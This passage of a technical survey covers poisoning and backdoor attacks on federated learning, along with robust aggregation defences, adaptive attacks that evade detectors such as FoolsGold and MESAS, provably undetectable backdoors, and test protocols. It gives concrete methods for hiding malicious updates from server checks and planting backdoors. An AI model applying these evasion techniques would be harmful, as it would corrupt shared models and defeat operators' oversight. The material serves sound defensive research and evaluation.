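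The server still needs a robust rule to combine the running averages. Karimireddy and colleagues propose centred clipping, in which the server subtracts the previous round's result from each client's vector and shortens any difference that exceeds a fixed length. The server then adds the average of the clipped differences to the previous result.

They prove that with momentum and a suitable robust rule, the average squared length of the true gradient after T rounds is at most of the order of

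σ √((1/n + δ)/T)

This bound shrinks towards zero as training continues, unlike the error of a server without memory. Adding clients helps much less than it would without attackers. Going from 10 to 1,000 clients lowers the bound by 29% if 10% of them are malicious, and by 90% if all are honest.

The proof assumes IID data and a smooth loss, and it requires the momentum to approach 1 as the planned training run gets longer. For centred clipping, it also assumes that at most 10% of clients are malicious, and it contains a constant of 4,000 that Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to reduce. The bound therefore describes how the error shrinks but is too loose to predict its size in a real system. A small gradient doesn't guarantee a good model, and the result doesn't cover backdoors, which don't have to raise the overall loss.

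The experimental results are more encouraging than the constant suggests. The experiments used a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, of which 5 were malicious, or 11 in the tests of inner-product manipulation. Momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping performed almost as well against both *A Little Is Enough* and inner-product manipulation as training did without an attack. However, some of these tests may have had only two runs.

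Non-IID data weaken the argument, because averaging over time doesn't remove lasting differences between clients. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, bound the spread of honest clients' running averages. With constant momentum, their bound on the average squared distance from the mean settles at

ζ² + (1 − c)σ²

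where ζ² measures how much the clients' true gradients differ. Momentum reduces only the second term. If honest clients typically differ by 0.5σ because of their data, an attacker's shift of 0.5σ lies about one standard deviation out at c = 0.99, not seven.

### Attackers who move between clients

All of this assumes that the same clients are malicious throughout. If the attacker can take over different clients in every round, the lower bound for servers without memory applies to every method. In the example with 1,000 clients, the values of θ − 10 would come from a new random group each time, as rare honest examples do, so client names would not help distinguish the two. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance. Registration stops one client from posing as another, but it does not stop an intruder from breaking into registered machines one after another.

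Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, study clients that switch between honest and malicious behaviour only some of the time. They point out that averaging over many past rounds can then do harm, because a client that has become honest may still send a running average that includes values from when it was malicious.

Suppose 10% of clients are malicious in each round and c = 0.99. Every 10 rounds the attacker moves to a new 10%, leaving a shift in the running average of each client it controlled. After 60 rounds it has controlled 60% of the clients, and the first group's averages retain about 61% of their shift. The median of all the running averages now lies among the shifted values, although 90% of clients were honest in every round.

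Dorfman and colleagues compare how much history several methods depend on. ByzantineSGD and SafeguardSGD both keep statistics on each client and filter out clients whose statistics are far from the median. The right-hand column gives values for a run of 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors except in the last row.

| Method | Growth with the number of rounds T | Rounds of history when T = 10,000 |
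|---|---|---|
| ByzantineSGD | T | 10,000 |
| SafeguardSGD | T^(5/8) | about 316 |
| Worker momentum | √T | about 100 |
| DynaBRO | log T, on average | about 13 |

DynaBRO is their own method. Each client could leave attackers less room by averaging its gradient over a very large batch, since the noise in honest gradients shrinks as batches grow. But the theory requires batches of about T examples, where T is the number of rounds, so over 10,000 rounds a client would have to process some 100 million examples.

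DynaBRO gets nearly the same benefit from occasional large batches. In each round the server draws a random number J, which is 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, and so on. Clients compute gradients from batches of 1, 2^(J−1) and 2^J examples. The server applies a robust rule to each batch size separately, which gives the results G(0), G(J−1) and G(J), and then takes its step with

G(0) + 2^J (G(J) − G(J−1))

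If 2^J exceeds T, it uses G(0) alone. The factor 2^J offsets the rarity of large values of J, so on average the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the result for the largest batch. For T = 10,000, that batch has 8,192 examples, but a client processes only about 20 per round on average. The steps are somewhat noisier as a result.

A large batch takes several rounds to collect, and an attacker might switch clients before it is complete. Dorfman and colleagues therefore add a filter against the large errors this could cause. They prove that DynaBRO learns almost as fast as the best methods for fixed attackers if switches occur in no more than about √T rounds, or about 100 in this example. Beyond that, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of switches.

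Their proof requires IID data and a fixed limit on the noise in every gradient, whereas Karimireddy and colleagues limit only the variance of that noise. The guarantee is also poorly suited to a service that picks a few hundred phones out of millions each round, because the set of malicious participants can change in nearly every round even if the attacker never takes over a new phone.

### Many parameters

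In the earlier example with a million parameters, a large change to one coordinate barely altered an update's distance from the mean. The largest change that can hide this way grows with the number of coordinates. Suppose honest updates vary independently in each of d coordinates with standard deviation σ. Two honest updates then lie at a squared distance of about 2dσ² from each other. If an attacker sends the exact mean of the honest updates plus an amount B in one coordinate, the squared distance to an honest update is about

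dσ² + B²

The malicious update is as close to the honest updates as they are to each other whenever B is at most σ√d. With a million parameters, B can be as large as 1,000 standard deviations.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, prove that this leeway exists in the robust rules of the time and grows at least as fast as the p-th root of d. For ordinary distance, p is 2, which gives the square root above. They used this leeway to build an attack that worked well against models for MNIST and CIFAR-10. A proof that training converges doesn't rule out such an attack, because convergence means only that the model settles where the gradient is small, and a neural network has many such places, some of which give a useless model.

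The second stage of the Bulyan defence keeps only values near the median of each coordinate. This excludes any single enormous entry and provably reduces the attacker's leeway to the order of 1/√d. Because Bulyan averages n − 4f values per coordinate, it needs more than four clients for every malicious one. It is also still vulnerable to the attack in *A Little Is Enough*, which makes no large change to any coordinate.

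Stopping both kinds of attack requires a limit on the total error that doesn't grow with d. Theorists have found rules that achieve this by searching, as spectral filters do, for directions in which the updates vary more than honest ones should. These rules are hard to use on large models because, according to Karimireddy and colleagues, the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. For a million parameters, a table of how every pair of coordinates varies together has a trillion entries, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes each.

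Practical versions have to take shortcuts to limit computation. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) presents HIDRA, an attack that exploits this bottleneck. Against these practical versions, HIDRA produces an error that does depend on the number of parameters. A shortcut can void a proof's guarantee. For example, suppose a server splits each update into 1,000 blocks and checks them separately. If each check lets through a shift of length 1, the whole update can shift by √1,000, or about 32.

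The mathematics of the original rules is still correct, so a faster algorithm could restore the guarantee. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents one whose running time grows only slightly faster than the size of its input, and claims to be the first with strong limits on the error at that speed. In its experiments, the algorithm nullified many existing poisoning attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack. The limit on the error should also hold for new attacks if honest updates behave as the proof assumes.

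### Backdoors that are hard to find in principle

The results above concern updates that a server can inspect during training. Two other papers are about whether anyone could find a backdoor in the finished model.

*Attack of the Tails*, which introduced backdoors on rare inputs, also proves that checking a network for backdoors is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. The proof uses logical puzzles in which the task is to determine whether any combination of true and false values meets a list of conditions. It turns each puzzle into a neural network that differs from a known harmless function only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for detecting any difference between the two would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

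A companion result shows that networks can have backdoors that gradient-based searches may miss, because the inputs that trigger them occupy an extremely small part of the input space and the gradient elsewhere need not point towards it. For example, if a backdoor required each of 100 features to fall in the top tenth of its range, a random input would trigger it with a probability of 1 in 10^100.

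Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use cryptography to make a stronger claim about specific backdoor constructions. One uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The attacker adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, and changes the model's answer if it is. Someone who lacks the key and can only query the model cannot feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

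Someone who can read the model's code might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give another construction, for a simple type of model built on random features, in which the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Under the standard assumption that a certain mathematical problem is hard, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with access to all its parameters and the training data.

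Neither paper shows that ordinary poisoning gets past ordinary filters. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a filter can still catch most real attacks. The defender also often has evidence that these proofs leave out, such as the training examples, the updates and who sent them. In Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions, the attacker trains the whole model, as a hired company would. A client that sends one update among hundreds can't choose the model's random numbers or add a signature check to its code. The results do mean that when the supplier is untrusted, a clean scan of a finished model can't prove that it has no backdoor.

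### Poisoned data compared with poisoned updates

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that update poisoning is not stronger than data poisoning in one setting. The 2019 survey of federated learning had conjectured that it is provably stronger. In this setting, each user has a personal model θ, and all users share a global model ρ. Training minimises each user's loss plus a penalty, such as λ(ρ − θ)², that pulls the personal and global models together. The attacker is one of the users and wants ρ to reach a chosen target.

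The theorem assumes that the losses are convex, the learning rate is constant, and any user who supplies enough honest data gets the personal model that fits those data. Under these conditions, an attacker can bring the shared model to a target by sending malicious gradients that converge if and only if some dataset can bring the model as close to that target as the attacker likes.

The proof works backwards from the gradient to a model and then to data. Suppose λ = 1/2, so each user's gradient is ρ − θ, and ten honest users have plenty of data that fit θ = 0. The attacker wants ρ = 1, where the honest gradients add up to 10, so the attacker's gradient must be −10 to cancel them. A user whose personal model is θ = 11 would have that gradient. The attacker therefore supplies many examples with answers that fit θ = 11, from which honest software computes the required gradient.

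An attack can be as powerful as another and still be easier to detect. In this example, the attacker's answers to ordinary questions would be 11 where everyone else's are 0, and with 1,000 honest users they would need to be 1,001. For linear regression, Farhadkhani and colleagues show that a single poisoned example is enough, but its inputs grow in proportion to the number of users N and its answer in proportion to N². They concede that basic outlier detection could flag it. The attacker can instead supply on the order of N² examples with inputs of ordinary size.

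However, they argue that data poisoning is harder to detect than a gradient attack in one respect. The attacker can hand over the whole dataset and prove that every computation was correct. Where people disagree about the right answer, as in content moderation, the attacker can also claim to hold an unusual opinion, and a server that discards outliers would silence people who really do hold minority opinions.

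With the unsquared penalty λ|ρ − θ|, no user's gradient can be longer than λ, so one user can't outweigh ten. In a test on handwritten digits with ten honest users, an attacker tried to make the shared model label every digit one too high. The attack succeeded with the squared penalty but failed with the unsquared one.

Deep networks generally fall outside the theorem. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not what the network computes, so data can't determine a unique set of parameters. The theorem can apply when users retrain only the last layer and the attacker can produce inputs with the required internal representation. This fits the experiments of Bouaziz and colleagues, who made whole networks useless with poisoned data but found malicious gradients more effective overall.

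The 2024 paper by Farhadkhani and colleagues asks a different question, which is whether defending against arbitrary updates is excessive if attackers can only poison data. It compares the best guarantees available against each kind of attacker, without converting one attack into the other. For f malicious clients out of n, the paper proves that no method based on the clients' gradients can guarantee an error below the order of

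(f/n) × ζ²/μ

even if the attackers only change their data. It also proves that worker momentum with the trimmed mean achieves an error of this order when attackers can send anything. The loss need not be convex, but it must satisfy a condition that ties the size of the gradient to the distance from the lowest loss, which many neural networks may not meet.

The lower limit again rests on two cases that look the same. Suppose the best θ is 0 for the data of eight out of ten clients and 4 for the data of the other two. If those two are malicious, the right answer is 0. But if they are honest clients with unusual data, and two of the eight are malicious clients copying the majority, the right answer is the honest average, which is 1. Tracking each client across rounds doesn't help, because every client sends gradients consistent with the same data in each round. No detector can tell the two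 cases apart from the gradients alone, because each gradient is exactly what an honest client with that data would send.

The two guarantees match in how the error grows, but not in its size. With 10 malicious clients out of 100, the constants in the proofs put the unavoidable error at 0.03 ζ²/μ and the guaranteed maximum at 3.8 ζ²/μ, about 137 times as large. The proofs therefore do not rule out that arbitrary updates are far more harmful than poisoned data.

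Farhadkhani and colleagues also consider an attacker who corrupts b of each client's m examples. This adds an error on the order of (b/m) × σ²/μ, where σ² now measures variation within a client's own data. So when clients differ more from one another than their own examples do, poisoning a few clients completely adds more error than poisoning every client slightly, for the same share of bad examples. These results cover only untargeted attacks, and they leave the comparison for targeted attacks open.

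## Tests with attackers who know the defence

Few proofs apply to defences as people use them on neural networks, so the evidence for most defences comes from experiments. These often reuse older attacks designed against other defences. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence's rule and settings, designs the attack to get past them, and tunes it as carefully as the defender tuned the defence.

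Tests with and without attackers who know the defence can give opposite results. FoolsGold is a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates to the network's last layer resemble one another. Krauß and Dmitrienko (*Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, 2023) tested it on CIFAR-10 with a backdoor that worked on 62.0% of marked images when the server had no defence. FoolsGold cut this to 1.9%. The attackers then replaced the last layer of their models with one trained on honest data. This modified attack worked on 63.5% of marked images, the same rate as it achieved with no defence.

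### Adding the detector to the attacker's loss

Bagdasaryan and colleagues proposed a general method for evading a known detector, which they call constrain-and-scale. The attacker trains a backdoored model X by minimising

L = α L_class + (1 − α) L_ano

L_class is the loss on a mix of ordinary and backdoor examples, so lowering it keeps the model accurate while teaching it the backdoor. L_ano measures how anomalous the model would look to the server's detector, and α sets the balance between the two. As in model replacement, the attacker then multiplies the difference between X and the current shared model G by a factor γ. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the detection algorithm, citing Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

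Scaling can undo the concealment. Suppose a detector measures the cosine between each submitted model and G, and the difference X − G is at right angles to G and 1% of its length. The cosine is then 0.99995. If the attacker scales the difference by 100, the factor that gave full replacement in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, the cosine drops to 0.71. The attacker therefore has to find a backdoored model very close to G or use a smaller γ. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested constrain-and-scale on a model that predicts the next word in Reddit comments, using 1 − cos(X, G) as L_ano. It gave a more accurate backdoor than scaling alone while keeping the submitted model similar to G.

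If the detector checks only the length of an update, the attacker doesn't need the extra term and can train the backdoor freely, then scale the update to the longest length allowed. If the server keeps that limit secret, the attacker can estimate it by training several honest models and measuring their updates, or by having one client send longer and longer updates until the server bans it. When 5 of 100 clients in a round were malicious and shared the work, their updates had ordinary lengths and the backdoor worked about half the time.

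The attacker can also choose a backdoor that is easier to hide, unless the test fixes the backdoor in advance. Getting the model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "palatable" required an update of length 89.5. With the more common word "delicious", the length was 53.3, and changing "is" to the rarer "tastes" reduced it to 26.7.

On CIFAR-10, a server that rejected client models with low accuracy would have lost many honest contributions. Over 100 rounds late in training, 28 of 100 clients submitted at least one model with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, because their data were so uneven.

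Bagdasaryan and colleagues mostly show evasion by plotting malicious and honest updates together, rather than by reporting a detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate. The plots support the claim that the updates overlap on the plotted measure, but they don't show that one update would pass all the checks at once.

### Staying close in accuracy and distance

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018), the server runs two checks. It flags an update if the resulting model is much less accurate on validation data than a model built from everyone else's updates. It also flags an update whose distances from the others differ too much from the distances among honest updates.

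Their attacker controls one client and wants the shared model to misclassify a few chosen inputs. The client minimises

λ L(chosen inputs with false labels; w) + L(D; w) + ρ |δ − δ̄|

Here w is the client's model, D is its honest data, δ is its update, and δ̄ is the average of the other clients' updates in the previous round. The first term trains the model on the false labels, and λ offsets the server's averaging. The second term keeps validation accuracy high, and the third keeps the update close to the honest ones. Unlike constrain-and-scale, this method enlarges only the malicious part of the update.

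The main tests used ten clients with IID data from Fashion-MNIST, and the attacker wanted one picture of a sandal classified as a sneaker. The server allowed an accuracy gap of up to 10%. The malicious update passed this check in 10 of 15 rounds with the stealth terms, and never without them.

To improve the attack, Bhagoji and colleagues alternated between the goals instead of combining them in one sum. The client first takes a step that lowers the loss on the false label and enlarges that step by λ. It then takes ten steps that lower only the stealth terms, and repeats the cycle. The malicious model's validation accuracy stayed close to the shared model's, and the update's distances from honest updates followed the honest range throughout.

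The table shows that concealment slowed the attack, as measured by the shared model's confidence in the false label. In the last column, the attacker also estimated the other clients' next combined update by assuming it would be the same as their previous one.

| Round | No stealth terms | Alternating method | Alternating method with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
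| 4 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

By round 4, concealment had hardly hindered the attacker. The method also worked against Krum, which selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. Against the median, the attack without stealth terms reached a confidence of about 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds, and the attacker didn't have to enlarge the update.

IID data made this test hard for the attacker because honest updates were similar. The test was otherwise easy because the attacker needed to change the model's prediction for only one image, one client in ten was malicious in every round, and the allowed 10% gap in accuracy was generous for such similar honest data.

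### When one weight has to balance several checks

A server can combine many checks, and an attacker can add a loss term for each, but these terms may differ greatly in size. In an example by Krauß and Dmitrienko, the main loss is 10, one evasion term is 1 and another is 0.0001. Halving the larger evasion term lowers the total 10,000 times as much as halving the smaller one, so the smaller one has almost no effect on training. The weight α can't correct this because it multiplies both evasion terms equally.

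Krauß and Dmitrienko multiply each term by its own factor so that all the terms start at the size of the largest. In the example, the factors are 10 and 100,000, and every term starts at 10. The attacker can then use α to set the balance between attack and evasion. They found that calculating the factors once, at the start, worked better than recalculating them during training. They also tried an existing method for finding the best compromise between several goals, but it produced models with poor accuracy.

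Rescaling makes the terms equal in size, but some are still harder to optimise than others. One metric may fall into the honest range after a few steps while another barely moves, so the attacker may still have to adjust the training by hand.

### MESAS

Krauß and Dmitrienko designed their own defence, MESAS, to make this balancing as hard as possible. It calculates six numbers for each client's model, both for the whole network and for each layer:

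- the distance from the shared model
- the cosine with the shared model
- the number of parameters that increased
- the variance of the parameters
- the largest change to any parameter
- the smallest change that isn't zero

For each number, the server finds the median across clients and compares the values above it with those below, which should look alike if all clients are honest. Three statistical tests compare the two sides' averages, spreads and overall distributions, and a further rule flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean. If a test finds a significant difference, MESAS splits the values into two groups and discards the clients in the smaller one. It repeats this until the tests find no significant difference.

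In the main experiments, 20 clients, 9 of them malicious, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table shows the percentage of marked images on which the backdoor worked after the attack.

| Defence | Basic attack | More poisoned data | More poison, honest last layer | Distance matched to honest models | Very uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9 | 62.0 | 63.5 | 83.7 | 77.4 |
| FoolsGold | 1.9 | 1.9 | 63.5 | 1.9 | 76.0 |
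| Krum | 83.5 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 44.1 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 85.8 | 76.4 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 84.5 | 79.2 |
| FLTrust | 23.1 | 49.7 | 45.5 | 74.7 | 81.6 |
| MESAS | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

MESAS was the only defence that stopped every version, but some of the comparisons are harsh. Krum's proof requires 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of malicious clients and n is the total. With 9 malicious clients out of 20, the two sides are equal, so Krum had no guarantee. Without a defence, the attack that matched honest clients' distances also cut ordinary accuracy from 63.0% to 49.2%, which an operator with test data would notice. In the test with very uneven data, the shared model was only 36.5% accurate before the attack, so few people would have used it.

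The strongest evidence for MESAS comes from its designers' attempts to break it. By rescaling the losses, they brought four of its six numbers (the distance, the cosine, and the largest and smallest changes) into the honest range at the same time. MESAS still detected the attack from the variance and the count of increased parameters. In a few experiments they also matched the variance, which severely reduced accuracy, but they never matched the count.

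They explain that the count is hard to imitate because it depends only on the sign of each change. Making a change slightly larger or smaller usually leaves its sign the same, so the count's gradient is zero and can't guide the attacker's training. But an attacker could train with a smooth approximation of the sign, as Athalye and colleagues did against defences that hide gradients, or edit the update after training.

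An attacker who cannot correct the count of increased parameters through training may still be able to correct it by editing the update afterwards. Suppose 520,000 of a million parameters increased in a malicious model, whereas about 500,000 did in honest ones. The attacker could turn the 20,000 smallest increases into decreases of the same size. This corrects the count without altering the update's length or its largest and smallest changes. If the changes are roughly normally distributed, the edit moves the update by less than 1% of its length, so the backdoor would probably survive. The attacker would have to repeat this in every layer, and the variance would remain a problem.

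MESAS can also discard updates from honest clients. In a test of a backdoor that used correctly labelled images, it discarded nine of the 11 honest updates (81%). The shared model was still free of the backdoor but learned from only two clients in that round.

The number of tests adds to this risk. The server computes six numbers for the whole network and six for each of 20 layers, and it runs three tests on each number, which makes 378 tests per pass. At a significance level of 1%, about four of these would give false alarms when every client is honest. The server therefore needs a much stricter level. Krauß and Dmitrienko acknowledge that the right level depends on how the data are distributed and may need adjusting for new tasks.

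### Automatic adaptation

An attacker doesn't need to match the average honest client, only to stay within the limits that the server accepts. Krauß, König and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, use this to replace hand tuning. Their method, AutoAdapt, treats each detection metric as a constraint:

minimise the attack's loss, subject to a(i) ≤ m(i) ≤ b(i) for every metric i

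Here m(i) is the value of a metric for the malicious model, and a(i) and b(i) are the ends of its permitted range. AutoAdapt solves the problem with an augmented Lagrangian, a standard optimisation technique that adds a penalty for each broken limit and adjusts the penalties as it runs.

A model with one adjustable number u shows how a textbook version works. The attack would do best at u = 5, so its loss is (u − 5)²/2, but the server rejects anything above 2. The attacker minimises

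(u − 5)²/2 + [max(0, p + u − 2)]²/2

The pressure p starts at 0. After each solution, p becomes max(0, p + u − 2), so it grows as long as u is above the limit of 2. The successive solutions give u = 3.5, 2.75, 2.38 and 2.19, approaching 2. The pressure settles at 3 without the attacker having to guess that value.

With a fixed weight c on a penalty of u²/2, the solution would be 5/(1 + c). A weight of 1 gives 2.5, which the server rejects, while a weight of 4 gives 1, which passes but leaves half of the permitted range unused. Only a weight of 1.5 gives the limit of 2, and with six metrics in every layer the attacker would have to find dozens of such weights. The constrained version also does not penalise a metric that is already within its range.

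Krauß and colleagues report that AutoAdapt can adapt to several metrics at once and present it as a challenge to defences that rely on multiple metrics. MESAS is such a defence, so its resistance to rescaled losses is weak evidence that it would withstand a constrained attack on all of its metrics.

### Trying updates on a copy of the defence

Some attackers avoid needing gradients by running the defence themselves, as Fang and colleagues did with Krum. The orchestrated attack that Shaaban and colleagues published in 2026 extends this approach to other defences.

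An attacker can simulate defences that use counts, clusters or yes-or-no decisions, because the attacker only needs to see which updates pass. Suppose the attacker has already chosen a harmful direction and wants the longest step the server will accept. If the server accepts every step up to some limit, the attacker can search for that limit by halving the remaining range with each trial. Ten trials locate it to within a thousandth of the original range. Searching over many directions takes far longer, so attackers usually choose the direction by other means and combine it with simulation.

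The method depends on simulating the defence that the server actually uses. The model partly recovered from Shaaban and colleagues' attack when the server used Krum instead of the defence they had simulated. That result measures how well the attack transfers to an unexpected defence. It is not an adaptive test of Krum, because the attack was not tuned to Krum.

### A benchmark of 2,040 settings

Researchers often test a defence on its own, against a few attacks and in settings they chose themselves. The *SoK* benchmark by Zhang and colleagues compares many methods under the same conditions. It combines 15 attacks, 17 defences, two image datasets, two training algorithms, and IID and non-IID data, for a total of 2,040 settings. The table shows percentages averaged across attacks, training algorithms and types of data. The two accuracy columns cover untargeted attacks, and the last column covers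 backdoors and other targeted attacks on handwritten digits.

| Rule | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 |
| Centred clipping | 66.8 | 61.9 | 74.1 |
| Norm clipping | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 |

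FLTrust did best in all three columns, helped by a small set of clean data that the other rules in the table don't use. Centred clipping, which has a proof of convergence when clients use momentum, did only slightly better than the plain mean. Clipping the length of updates helped against untargeted attacks but made almost no difference to targeted ones.

Two of the simplest attacks did great damage on CIFAR-10. Sending random noise reduced average accuracy from 71.2% to 50.3%, and reversing the sign of the gradient reduced it to 54.2%. *A Little Is Enough* reduced it only to 70.1%. On handwritten digits, however, it was among the most harmful attacks, reducing accuracy from 95.1% to 57.6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute its weakness on CIFAR-10 to the small shift its formula recommends, and say the shift would need tuning by hand.

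An attacker who wanted to succeed would do that tuning. The low score therefore measures how the attack performs at one setting, not how much damage it could do. The benchmark includes attacks with built-in evasion, such as constrain-and-scale and the alternating method, but it doesn't redesign each attack for each of the 17 defences. For example, it describes a version of Fang and colleagues' attack that is built to get past Krum.

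Averages also hide the worst case. A defence that keeps accuracy at 90% against nine attacks and 10% against a tenth has an average of 82%. An attacker who knows the defence will choose the tenth attack, so the relevant figure is 10%. The benchmark is useful for ruling out defences that fail against simple, existing attacks, but a defence with a good average still needs to be tested against an adaptive attack.

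Zhang and colleagues recommend Krum and Multi-Krum when data poisoning is a concern, but this advice needs care. In the tests of MESAS, a backdoor was far more successful under Krum than under plain averaging. The share of malicious clients may explain part of the disagreement, since it was just outside the conditions of Krum's proof in those tests.

### What makes a test too easy or too hard

The strength of *A Little Is Enough* varies, which shows why testing on one easy dataset is risky. On CIFAR-10, with the recommended shift, the attack is nearly harmless even without a defence, so someone who tested a defence only there might wrongly conclude that it had stopped the attack. A comparison with an undefended model would reveal the mistake. Even the large benchmark uses only handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, so its rankings may not hold for text or larger images.

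Unrealistic client data can also make a defence look better than it is. Krauß and Dmitrienko point out that many "non-IID" tests make every client's data unbalanced to a similar degree. Honest models then lie at similar distances from the shared model, which makes a malicious one easier to spot. In their own test with very uneven data, each client has random amounts of data from a random set of classes. They say that nobody had tested defences under such conditions before, but this seems too strong, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already used a Dirichlet distribution to give clients different mixes of classes.

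Uneven data reduce accuracy even without an attack. In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 tests with one gradient step per round, accuracy across defences averaged 74.7% with IID data and 63.0% with non-IID data when every client was honest. If a study reported only accuracy under attack, readers would wrongly attribute that difference of nearly 12 points to the attacker.

Defences may rely on weaknesses in existing attacks. *Poisoning with a Pill* (2026) argues that current attacks change all of a model's parameters in the same way, which makes them easier to detect, although only some parameters matter much to the attack. Defences mostly examine statistics of the whole update, so a change confined to a few influential parameters might get through, as in the earlier example of a million-parameter update with one altered coordinate.

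An all-knowing attacker is arguably unrealistic too. Several attacks in the benchmark require the honest clients' current updates, which a real client wouldn't normally see. Nine malicious clients out of 20 is also an extreme share for most services. A defence that fails only under these conditions may still be worth using, especially if the alternative is plain averaging.

This objection applies to some kinds of knowledge more than others. An attacker may learn the server's rule from published code or a former employee, and can estimate its thresholds by experiment. The attacker who defeated FoolsGold by copying an honest last layer needed only the rule and the client's own data. Bhagoji and colleagues' attacker used information from earlier rounds instead of the other clients' current updates. An adaptive test can therefore assume a well-informed attacker without assuming that the attacker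 sees everything.

Defenders can also legitimately keep some things secret. DnC, one of the defences in the benchmark, randomly selects coordinates in each round and looks for outliers among them. In a fair test, the attacker would know how DnC selects coordinates but not which ones it will select next. If the defence works only while the rule itself stays secret, a single leak could remove its protection.

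### A test protocol

Someone who wants to test a defence, or to judge a published test, could use the following procedure:

1. Fix the defence's rule and thresholds on honest clients before designing the attack, and measure accuracy and false alarms when nobody attacks.
2. Write down what the attacker controls and knows. Run separate tests for an attacker who knows only the rule, one who also knows the thresholds, and one who also sees the honest updates. If an attacker does worse with more knowledge, the attack needs more work.
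3. Start with simple attacks, such as noise and reversed gradients, at several strengths. Run each one against an undefended model as well, to confirm that it does harm.
4. Give the attacker a constraint for every check the server makes. Where a check provides no useful gradient, try a smooth approximation, edit the finished update, or search with a copy of the defence.
5. Test the attack's code in two parts. With the harmful goal switched off, the update should pass the checks about as often as an honest one. With the checks switched off, the attack should succeed. If either part fails, a defeat by the full defence proves little.
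6. Allow as many trial settings for the attack as the defence received, including different triggers, targets and starting times. Choose the best setting on one group of random seeds and report results on another. An attack that succeeds by luck in 5% of runs would succeed at least once in 50 trials about 92% of the time.
7. Run the whole attack on at least two datasets of different difficulty, and report damage and detection together. Give the worst result for each defence alongside the average.
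8. Publish the code and the settings, and ask people who didn't design the defence to attack it. The designers of MESAS made a serious attempt to break their own method, but other attackers may try things they didn't consider.

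## Evidence from large training runs and deployed systems

Many of the federated experiments described so far gave the attacker between a tenth and nearly half of the clients, often in simulations of at most 100 clients. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) asked what share of clients an attacker could control in a real service, then repeated the attacks with those smaller shares. Two of them work at Google, whose Gboard keyboard uses federated learning to predict the next word.

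### How many clients an attacker could control

By one estimate, an attacker could poison the data on at most about 0.1% of clients, or send malicious updates from at most about 0.01%. The second share is lower because the attacker has to break into each device and keep control of it. Both figures come from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from counts of compromised devices.

Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker controlling 0.01% of them would need 100,000 phones. At about $25 each, the study's price for a cheap phone, these would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to bypass each phone's security and evade Android's abuse checks. Some earlier attack papers assume the attacker controls a quarter of the clients, which for Gboard would mean 250 million phones.

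The estimate excludes fake clients, which PoisonedFL depends on, because it assumes the service keeps them out. *BadSampler* (2024) presents an attack on robust federated learning and states that its experiments stay within Shejwalkar and colleagues' proposed production ranges. This makes the ranges a shared test condition but doesn't confirm that they are accurate.

### How little damage followed

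The simulations used FEMNIST (handwritten letters and digits), CIFAR-10 and Purchase (shopping records). The server picked 25 or 50 clients each round. The table shows percentage accuracy under plain averaging.

| Dataset | Clients | No attack | Poisoned data on 0.1% of clients | Malicious updates from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
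| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The exact figures need some caution because the paper elsewhere gives FEMNIST losses of about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for malicious updates. Also, 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, so the simulation must have represented that share another way, perhaps by drawing malicious clients at that rate.

The losses are small mainly because attackers seldom take part. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 at random each round, only about 0.5% of rounds include an attacker. But if the server picks 5,000, the study's upper figure for production systems, about 39% of rounds would include one.

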